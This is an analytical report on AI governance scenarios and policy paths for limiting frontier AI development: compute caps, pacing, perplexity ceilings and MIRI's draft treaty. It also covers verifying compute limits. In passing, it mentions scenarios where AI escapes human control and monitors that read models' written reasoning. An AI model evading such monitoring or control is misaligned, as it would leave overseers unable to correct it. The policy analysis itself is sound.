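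The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a narrower set of scenarios in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) vary the speed of AI progress across four scenarios, in which it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the research, interviewed experts and extended past trends, then scored each scenario on nine abilities ranging from language to robotic intelligence. They assigned no probabilities and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four.

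The OECD paper's evidence ended in October 2025, and its slowest scenario is a plateau at roughly the level AI had reached by then. The models of 2026 have already passed that level, so one of the paper's four scenarios was out of date within a year, although the scenarios were explorations rather than forecasts. The British update, published four months later, has no plateau scenario. Even its lowest capability score, 1, means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

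The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the climate pathways as one model for its AI scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios with two endings each. According to the Centre's *The future of AI*, the scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. In the Plateau scenario, for instance, companies run short of good data and AI ends up as narrow, useful tools.

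The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from more than these two variables. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, and another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers (2^9). The team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it revised with the help of 20 outside experts.

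Choosing scenarios for their relevance can mislead readers about how likely each outcome is. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cause no large-scale misuse. It did not think these futures unlikely, but considered them less useful to policymakers. That is defensible for a planning exercise, but a reader who counted the scenarios would conclude that powerful open models nearly always lead to disaster.

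The Centre also gave each story a growth rate for the compute used in the largest training run, starting from about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The rate ranges from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth slows over time, most sharply in Plateau. These figures make the stories easier to compare, but the Centre wrote the stories first and chose the figures to fit, so they could not produce unexpected results as a climate model can.

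### A forecast and a plan from the same group

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* look alike because the same small group wrote both as detailed stories. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The story ends in a race to superintelligence or, on a second branch, in a slowdown. They reached the race ending without aiming for it, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. There is therefore less reason to call the slowdown a forecast, although both endings carry the same label.

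Because *AI 2027* is a forecast, its authors could grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The gap between leading American companies was zero to two months, against a forecast of three to nine.

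The grade depends on the averaging method. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent, but seven of them concern compute, so the authors averaged by category instead and got the lower figure. It would still be better for a panel to have outsiders grade its forecasts by a rule fixed in advance.

*AI 2040* combines a plan with a forecast. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt Plan A but does not expect them to. The part of the story that follows adoption is meant as a prediction. The project contrasts the plan with four alternatives, covering the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence. It adds that one reason so few people work out an AI policy proposal in this much detail is that the result may embarrass their own side.

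Plan A is close in structure to a research path, with an assumed policy followed by its forecast effects. But the same six people wrote the plan, recommend it and forecast how well it would work. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the story assumes politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028, and that it ignores the chance that the US government would take over the AI companies. If the reader is right, Plan A is less likely to happen, but its forecast effects could still be accurate. If a panel published separate judgments of how likely a policy is and what its effects would be, it would be clear which one a critic was disputing.

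### An early attempt at conditional forecasts

The workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in 2023 made policy part of its forecasts. The organizers first wrote four scenarios for 2030, varying how fast AI takes off, whether one actor or many lead, and whether labs and countries cooperate. In one, society chooses to stop at about the level of GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. In another, a multinational body runs the only superintelligent system. In the other two, AI escapes human understanding or control, and by 2030 humanity is either extinct or shrinking. The organizers chose to have the scenarios with cooperation end well and the others end in catastrophe, so the outcomes are not evidence that cooperation works.

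Over two days, about 20 forecasters and subject experts estimated the odds of events with and without particular policies. If governments did nothing, the participants estimated a 90 percent chance that AI agents would become more capable by improving their own surrounding software. The estimate fell to 67 percent if governments restricted access to models through their programming interfaces so that a model could not call itself, and to 60 percent if governments also banned publishing models above a certain power. The participants gave the access restriction a 7 percent chance of becoming policy by 2027.

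A government weighing that restriction would find the 23-point drop in the chance of self-improvement more useful than the 7 percent. Workshop participants also expected limits on compute to leave slightly more companies at the frontier, because the leaders could no longer extend their lead, but they thought the slowdown in capabilities would probably outweigh any extra racing.

Even so, the 23-point difference may not be the effect of the policy. Participants estimated how likely self-improvement is in a world where the restriction exists, and such a world may differ in other ways. They thought the United States was three times as likely to restrict compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first (30 percent compared with 10 percent). If governments restrict access mainly after AI has proved dangerous, self-improvement is already more likely in those worlds, and the comparison understates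 the restriction's effect. If governments restrict access mainly where companies are cautious anyway, the comparison overstates the effect. A panel can avoid this problem by telling its modelers to change only the policy.

The sample was also small, with five or six people answering each question on average, and the organizers warned against treating the results as authoritative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless recommends forecasts built on conditional questions, on the grounds that officials neglect forecasts partly because they don't show how a decision would change the outcome.

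### MIRI's four scenarios

The existing work closest to the proposed framework is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It describes four ways governments could respond to advanced AI and rates each for the same four risks. Barnett and Scher write for MIRI's technical governance team, not for the whole institute. The paper's main purpose is to organize about 400 research questions, so the ratings are a small part of it.

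In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies continue to lead AI development and governments intervene little, much as in 2025. Barnett and Scher think this would bring economic benefits fastest but could not last. They expect companies to fail to prevent other states from stealing their models, which would make the AI race closer. They also expect governments to step in once AI matters to national security.

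Under the US National Project, the US government would take charge of AI development, keep advanced AI from rival states and terrorists, race toward superintelligence and use its lead to dominate every other country. The idea draws on writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by Dario Amodei. It works only if the project keeps its lead, avoids sabotage and war, controls an intelligence explosion and then turns its technical advantage into a stable international order.

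In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, great powers hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them, much as nuclear powers deter attack. This requires no treaty, but security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and weak enough for rival states to monitor the projects and interfere.

Barnett and Scher favor the Off Switch and Halt scenario. Governments would first build an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere. Later they would use it to impose a worldwide moratorium, possibly for decades, until researchers could show good reason to believe that development was safe. Because a halt lacks support today, Barnett and Scher ask mainly for the off switch, which they think people with other worries, such as terrorism, should also want.

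The table gives their ratings and a few of the advantages and drawbacks they list. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid | Fast economic benefit, easy to implement | Corporate racing, few controls |
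| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | Central safeguards | Arms race, breaks international norms |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | Slower AI development, little cooperation needed | Uncertain stability, escalation |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | Careful development, international legitimacy | Hard to implement, slow AI benefits |

The table rates each risk separately, so it shows trade-offs that a single number for "AI risk" can't. Moving from Light-Touch to a US National Project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people get hold of powerful models, but raises the risks of war and lock-in. Readers can see this trade-off even if they disagree about which risks matter more.

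The ratings are harder to use. Barnett and Scher say the ratings come from their own analysis and follow mainly from the general description of each scenario. They do not tie "low", "mid" and "high" to probabilities or a time period, so "high" could mean 10 percent or 90 percent. They also do not say how confident they are in each rating.

Off Switch and Halt is rated at least as good as every alternative on all four risks. This remains true without the column for loss of control, which someone who thinks that danger is tiny might ignore. The ratings leave out AI's benefits, on which Light-Touch would presumably score best, so everything that counts against a halt is in the unrated column of drawbacks.

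Critics of a halt would also contest its "mid" rating for lock-in, which is the same as Light-Touch's. Hodak's worry about an exhaustive surveillance state is a worry about lock-in. Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and enforcement by many countries can reduce the danger. A critic who doubted that would raise the rating to "high", which would give a halt a real disadvantage in the comparison. Much of the public argument over limits on AI depends on how large this risk is, and nobody has modeled it.

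The table also treats failure inconsistently. The ratings for the US National Project reflect the many ways it could go wrong. The low ratings for a halt seem to describe one that works, and the chance of failure appears as "hard to implement". A moratorium that one major power secretly broke could carry a high risk of war and a high risk of loss of control. A fair comparison would rate a successful and a failed version of every scenario.

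Barnett and Scher openly call the three alternatives reckless. They also admit that they may have misrepresented other people's ideas, and they invite corrections. This helps readers allow for bias but does not remove it. The obvious next step is to have teams that favor rapid development or a national project assess the same four scenarios, using the same definitions of each risk, and see which cells of the table change.

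### What the existing work lacks

The exercises vary different things, and restrictions on AI play a different part in each.

| Exercise | Type | What varies | Part played by restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Exploration | Six uncertainties | UK policy left out, global cooperation is one factor |
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | Exploration | Speed of progress | Not the organizing variable |
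| Centre for Future Generations | Exploration | Speed and centralization | Events within some stories |
| *AI 2027* | Forecast | Race or slowdown | One of two endings |
| *AI 2040* | Plan | Plan A and four alternatives | The recommendation |
| Metaculus workshop | Conditional forecast | Speed, number of leaders, cooperation | A condition in some forecasts |
| Barnett and Scher | Exploration with a favored plan | Government response | Separates the scenarios |

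Existing AI scenarios share no inputs. The British government and the Centre for Future Generations both have a scenario called Take-Off. The British one is defined by how AI compares with human experts at cognitive tasks. The Centre's assumes a stated growth rate for compute, and in it AI comes to do AI research without human help and then reaches superintelligence. If the two scenarios led to different conclusions about a policy, readers couldn't tell whether the disagreement was about the policy itself or came from different assumptions about AI development. A few agreed trajectories for effective compute would reduce that doubt, even if the numbers were rough.

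The exercises are also not fully independent of one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland sat in the Centre's expert group, and Hobbs and Docherty contributed to it individually. The Centre took some of its upper limits on compute from *AI 2027*. Hobbs and colleagues thank the writing team of the International AI Safety Report for its input, and that report sets out nearly the same four possibilities for progress to 2030 as theirs. Such consultation improves each exercise, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that rapid progress is possible. Climate modelers routinely run other groups' scenarios through their own models, but none of these groups has done so.

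Finally, no exercise changes a restriction while holding everything else fixed. Barnett and Scher come close, but their scenarios also differ in who builds AI, how secure the projects are and how governments treat one another, so their ratings can't isolate the effect of a limit on training. The Centre for Future Generations could have run a cleaner test, because its 512 combinations include 256 pairs that differ only in whether a binding international agreement exists. Instead, the team merged the combinations that passed its filter into a handful of stories to make the results easier to read. That made sense for a planning document, but it lost the comparison that a government deciding on a limit would most want.

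## The range of research paths, from unrestricted scaling to strict limits

To change one restriction on AI and hold everything else fixed, a panel needs an exact statement of that restriction. "A pause" could mean that no company trains a larger model, that no company releases one, or that American companies stop while others carry on. A research path is exact enough to model once it answers five questions:

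- What do the rules limit: training compute, the compute that goes into research on better models, the measured capability of models, or the research itself?
- At what level do they set the limit?
- Whom do they bind: one company, one country or everyone?
- Who checks?
- What would loosen or tighten the limit?

Many proposals limit compute, but Casper (2025) warns that regulators still have to decide what to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) settle two such points in a draft treaty written at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Chips can calculate at different levels of precision, so a developer who performed 2 × 10^24 8-bit operations could argue that they amount to only 10^24 standard 16-bit ones. The draft has inspectors use whichever count is higher. It also separately limits further training of models that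 existed before the treaty, since otherwise a company could keep improving an old model for years.

Practice and proposals as of late 2026 fall into five paths, which run roughly from the loosest limits to the strictest.

### Unrestricted scaling

Under unrestricted scaling, developers may use as much compute as they can buy and make their models as capable as they can. Supporters stress that limits would delay AI's benefits. Even IFP, a Washington think tank that has proposed its own conditions for slowing some AI research, warns against deciding to do so lightly, because more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Supporters also want each country to make its own choices. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI in favor of "real AI sovereignty". The White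 House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes this as owning and using the best available technology.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest case for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue AI agents in real time (quoted in Willison, 2026). He does not think this justifies "racing forward at all costs". The argument is a good reason to keep building defenses, but it depends on developers being able to control the models they build for this purpose, which is disputed.

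Even unrestricted scaling needs a careful definition. Some governments already restrict exports of AI chips, so a world with no limits would be a change from the present. The panel would have to say whether those controls stay. If they do, scaling is unrestricted for American companies and partly restricted for Chinese ones. With no limits to verify, companies would have no duty to report their compute, so the modelers would know least about the path where compute grows fastest.

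The main drawback is that no rule requires anyone to stop when a model turns out to be dangerous, and a company that stops on its own initiative falls behind. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### Company commitments and government testing

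The United States moved from something close to unrestricted scaling toward this path during 2026. In May the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced new agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first to beat China. In August the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. Its terms are not public, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

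On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team tests whether this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator tests it again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

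The case for this path is that companies can start without waiting for a law and can change their tests as models change. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Some companies go further than the accord. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training on a large body of text, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both are real limits, but they apply only to Anthropic.

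The accord's main weakness is that it sets no level of capability or compute at which a company must stop. It also names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass after quite different tests. A panel would find this path the hardest to model, because its effect depends on what each company decides when a test goes badly.

An executive order issued the same day as the accord directed American agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. That would add to the competing definitions of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, for example, define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

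### Pacing

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes one signatory, the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction, and its list of options starts with a complete, temporary pause.

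IFP proposes a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move compute and talent to other work, such as running existing models for customers and building new applications. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own research could accept this rule, because they would expect it never to take effect.

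Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the most concrete plan. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which chips and for how long, and convert the hours into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In their example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. They suggest capping the capabilities share at 15 percent, which leaves the company free to use the rest to earn money or do safety research. This might gain a year, in which they hope governments would agree on something more durable.

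A cap on the share of its chips that a company may use for capabilities research allows more research as the company grows. Suppose a company with a million chips uses 640,000 of them for capabilities research. A 15 percent cap would cut this to 150,000. If the company then tripled its chips every year, it could return to 640,000 after about 16 months while still complying with the cap. The cap would still limit its research, since uncapped research would have grown too, but a panel that modeled the cap as a fixed amount of compute would overstate its effect more each year.

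The difficult step for the auditors is deciding which jobs count as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, and they concede that they cannot draw a clear line. They also warn that a company could follow the rules on most of its chips and hide or misreport the others. They have little confidence in any single detail of the plan, and they published it quickly because they think the matter is urgent.

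The AI Futures Project's earlier list includes a way around part of the sorting problem. The government would set two minimums, for instance 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, and companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and nearly all of its code. A company that used the safety compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies would keep their best production code out of the published work, which could make the safety research less useful. A company could also get around the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buying the data back. Companies would therefore have to promise not to buy such data or train on customers' conversations, and auditors with deep access, helped by whistleblowers,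 would check that they kept the promise.

The project also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only once it is at least nine months old. This is the same kind of rule as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but about twenty times as long. Auditors would need to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research.

The last option on the list limits assessed risk, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by several outside groups with the same access as employees. This would reward any measure that makes AI safer, including those that do not slow development. It would also give companies a strong motive to pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could target one company with it more easily than with a compute rule that applies to all.

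The main drawbacks of pacing are that it delays whatever benefits stronger models would bring and could let foreign developers catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That is plausible for companies that depend on copying, but the argument applies less to those that make their own advances.

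### Capability ceilings

Under a capability ceiling, developers may proceed until their models reach an agreed level and go further only after they have shown that their safeguards are good enough. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed basing such ceilings partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, comes from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed:

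log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the test text. A perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.99 means the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.69 means about 50 percent.

Pachocki thinks that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that methods such as fine-tuning then bring them out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists his prediction scores, where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4, which could reason usefully in writing, scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects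 more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He sets neither a first limit nor a date, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes, and does not say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. OpenAI's post of 30 November says that the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor models. It adds that the limits should concern how far AI exceeds people, and can rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow.

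An outside evaluator could verify a score by running each model on a secret text. Developers also see the loss fall during a training run, so they could stop at the ceiling, whereas they often discover a model's abilities only after building it. Scores are harder to compare across companies, as Microsoft's AI chief objected, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one developer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other splits it into 200, the first model scores 0.8 and the second scores 1.0. An evaluator could remove this difference by dividing by the number of characters instead, but differences in training data would remain.

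A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's admission that written reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, differ little on OpenAI's graph. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so a ceiling slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. OpenAI's test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement.

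Perplexity still has an advantage over compute. An employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. A perplexity ceiling captures the efficiency gains that improve pretraining, which a compute threshold misses. Because perplexity doesn't capture the other gains, a ceiling would need to combine it with tests of finished models, as Pachocki and OpenAI propose.

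The main drawback of a ceiling is delay, and its length depends on when the milestone is reached. If better monitoring arrives in a year, the delay is a year at most, but if it never arrives, the ceiling amounts to an indefinite halt for everyone who has agreed to it. A panel would need to model both cases and would have no data for choosing between them.

*AI 2040* describes an international version of this path. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and companies in several countries then scale up slowly toward superintelligence. All AI research is public, so every government can verify what is happening and enforce the guardrails. The drawback is that anyone who later breaks the deal starts with the best methods in the world. The deal also includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a name borrowed from nuclear deterrence.

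### A halt with limits on research

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using today's models. The 10^24 limit is far below current practice. Based on the Centre for Future Generations' figure, the largest run of 2024 used about 460 times that much compute, and Scher and colleagues estimate that even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

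To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. Running at full speed, they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so one hidden cluster of this size would be of little use for a banned run. But it would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the reporting of medium-sized runs on small clusters would depend on honesty and informants.

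Inspectors' work is easier because only a few companies have the compute for frontier models, as the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers point out in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors would still need to know what the chips are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the aim as letting an operator prove claims such as that a set of chips runs existing models and does not train new ones. So far, researchers have only developed components and run pilots, so Scher and colleagues would start with on-site inspectors and later move to tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

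The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspections, with exceptions for safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. Governments would watch for violations through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. An unfamiliar method in an approved training run would also be evidence of secret research.

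The United States and China would form the treaty's first executive council, which could admit other countries and veto the technical body's recommendations. Countries outside the treaty could not get AI chips. The restrictions would end only when conditions had changed, which might mean several years of success in solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor.

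Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They answer the objection that governments could abuse the system by arguing that unrestricted development is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument assumes that superintelligence is close enough for that to happen. Someone who thinks it is far off would see the burden of inspections without the benefit. Many countries would also object to two governments deciding how much AI everyone else may build.

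### A strict cap that limits less than it seems to

Suppose that every government adopted MIRI's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP but left researchers free to improve algorithms and publish the results. On a simple scale of strictness, this path would come right next to the full treaty. Its effect could be quite different. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after t years do as much as a run of

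10^24 × 3^t FLOP

does with today's methods. It would match a run of 10^26 after 4.2 years. From then on, this path would allow more capable models than a treaty with a cap a hundred times higher that kept methods frozen.

Inspections would weaken at the same rate. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit threefold every year, reaching a single chip after about two and a half years. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

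The threefold yearly gain might shrink under a cap. Researchers achieved it while their compute for experiments kept growing, and with less compute they might find fewer improvements. If the yearly gain fell from a factor of 3 to about 1.7, the path would need 8.4 years to pass the higher cap with frozen methods, so the cap would cause a longer delay than the threefold trend suggests.

### Four dimensions instead of one scale

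Free publication, like several other choices, has no fixed place on a scale from loose to strict. Alongside a training cap, it weakens the cap by spreading better methods. Under the AI Futures Project's rule on safety research, publication is the restraint, because it removes the reward for secret capabilities work. *AI 2040* and MIRI's treaty both aim to hold back superintelligence for years, but *AI 2040* would publish all AI research, while the treaty would ban the most important part of it.

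Which of two rules is stricter can also change as AI gets closer to automating research. In the AI Futures Project's modeling, a nine-month lag on models used for AI research allows faster progress than minimum shares for customers and safety at lower levels of capability, but slower progress at higher levels.

The effect of a limit also depends on which countries it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A moderate limit that binds every country could therefore hold back the world's best AI for longer than a complete halt in one country.

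A smaller set of dimensions than the five questions would do for comparing paths, as long as it gives different descriptions to paths that lead to different capabilities. Four seem to be enough:

- Compute: how much developers may use to train models and to do research.
- Methods: whether research on better algorithms is free, public or restricted.
- Reach: what share of the world's frontier developers the rules bind in practice, allowing for weak checks and evasion.
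- Trigger: the date, measurement or achievement that loosens or tightens the rules.

Larsen and Dean's analysis supports separating the first two. They point out that any plan that slows AI must either reduce an input, such as compute or human and automated labor, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently.

Dropping any of the four dimensions (compute, methods, reach and trigger) would make different paths look alike. Without methods, MIRI's treaty would look the same as a treaty with the same cap but open research. Without reach, an American halt would look like a worldwide one, and without a trigger, Pachocki's ceiling would look like a permanent ban at the same level. Without compute, Larsen and Dean's cap would be hard to tell from the commitments of late 2026. A capability ceiling needs no dimension of its own, because it leaves compute and methods unrestricted until a measurement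 triggers the stop.

| Path | Compute | Methods | Reach | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted scaling | No limit | Free | No rules to bind anyone | None |
| Commitments and testing | No common limit | Free | Companies that sign | Each company's judgment |
| Larsen and Dean | 15 percent share for capabilities research | Free, with less compute | Companies that join, or all in a country by law | A more durable agreement |
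| Pachocki's ceiling | Free up to the ceiling | Free up to the ceiling | Developers that agree | A model reaches the limit; better monitoring lifts it |
| *AI 2040*: Plan A | Slow joint scaling | Public | United States, China and others | No superintelligence before 2040 |
| MIRI's treaty | No run above 10^24 FLOP | Restricted | As many countries as possible | Proven alignment methods and other conditions |
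| The same cap with open research | No run above 10^24 FLOP | Free and public | As many countries as possible | Same as MIRI's treaty |

A panel could run the seven paths in the table, plus a version of MIRI's treaty that binds only the United States. Comparing the two versions of the 10^24 cap would show the effect of restricting research, and comparing the worldwide and U.S.-only versions of the treaty would show the effect of geographic reach, with everything else the same in each pair.

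The dimensions don't cover how intrusive the checks are. Two systems could limit compute equally well even if one required inspecting a few hundred data centers and the other also required questioning thousands of researchers. Hodak's objection to a ban concerns this difference, which belongs among the drawbacks of each path.

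## From compute to capability

A research path states how much compute developers may use and what research they may do. To estimate what AI could do by 2030 on each path, a panel needs a model that predicts capability from those rules, as climate models predict warming from emissions. Climate models start from physical laws, but the link from compute to capability is estimated from trends over the past decade or so, and those trends are changing because AI now does some of the research.

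### Effective compute

As an equation, effective compute is

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

C(t) is the number of FLOP that developers use at time t, for instance on the largest training run. A(t) is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen since a base year. If the base year is 2026 and A reaches 9 in 2028, the same result then takes one-ninth as many FLOP as it did in 2026.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI could progress beyond human level, gives growth rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency, drawing partly on Epoch AI's data. Better chips have raised compute per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Together, these have increased the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year. Better algorithms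 have cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of about three a year, and perhaps six for recent models.

Suppose that the largest run of 2026 used 10^27 FLOP, a round number chosen for illustration, and that these rates held until 2030.

| Year | C (FLOP) | A at 3× a year | E at 3× a year | A at 6× a year | E at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^27 | 1 | 10^27 | 1 | 10^27 |
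| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 9 | 1.4 × 10^29 | 36 | 5.8 × 10^29 |
| 2030 | 2.6 × 10^29 | 81 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 1,296 | 3.3 × 10^32 |

Effective compute grows about 21,000-fold in four years at the lower rate of algorithmic progress and about 330,000-fold at the higher one. Genewein and colleagues use the lower rate and round total growth down to tenfold a year, which would give 10,000-fold over four years.

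Engineers can check compute (C) against chip sales, electricity use and company accounts, but nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency (A) directly. Researchers estimate it by taking an old result, such as a score on an image-recognition test, and working out how much compute modern methods need to match it. The estimate depends on which result they choose. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of A's growth ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. Over four years, the lowest would multiply A by 81 and the highest by about 13 million. A panel could not publish a useful range for 2030 from figures that far apart, so it would have to agree early on how to measure A.

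### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law describes how a model's error at predicting text falls as developers train it with more compute. In a simple form,

error = L_min + a × C^(−b)

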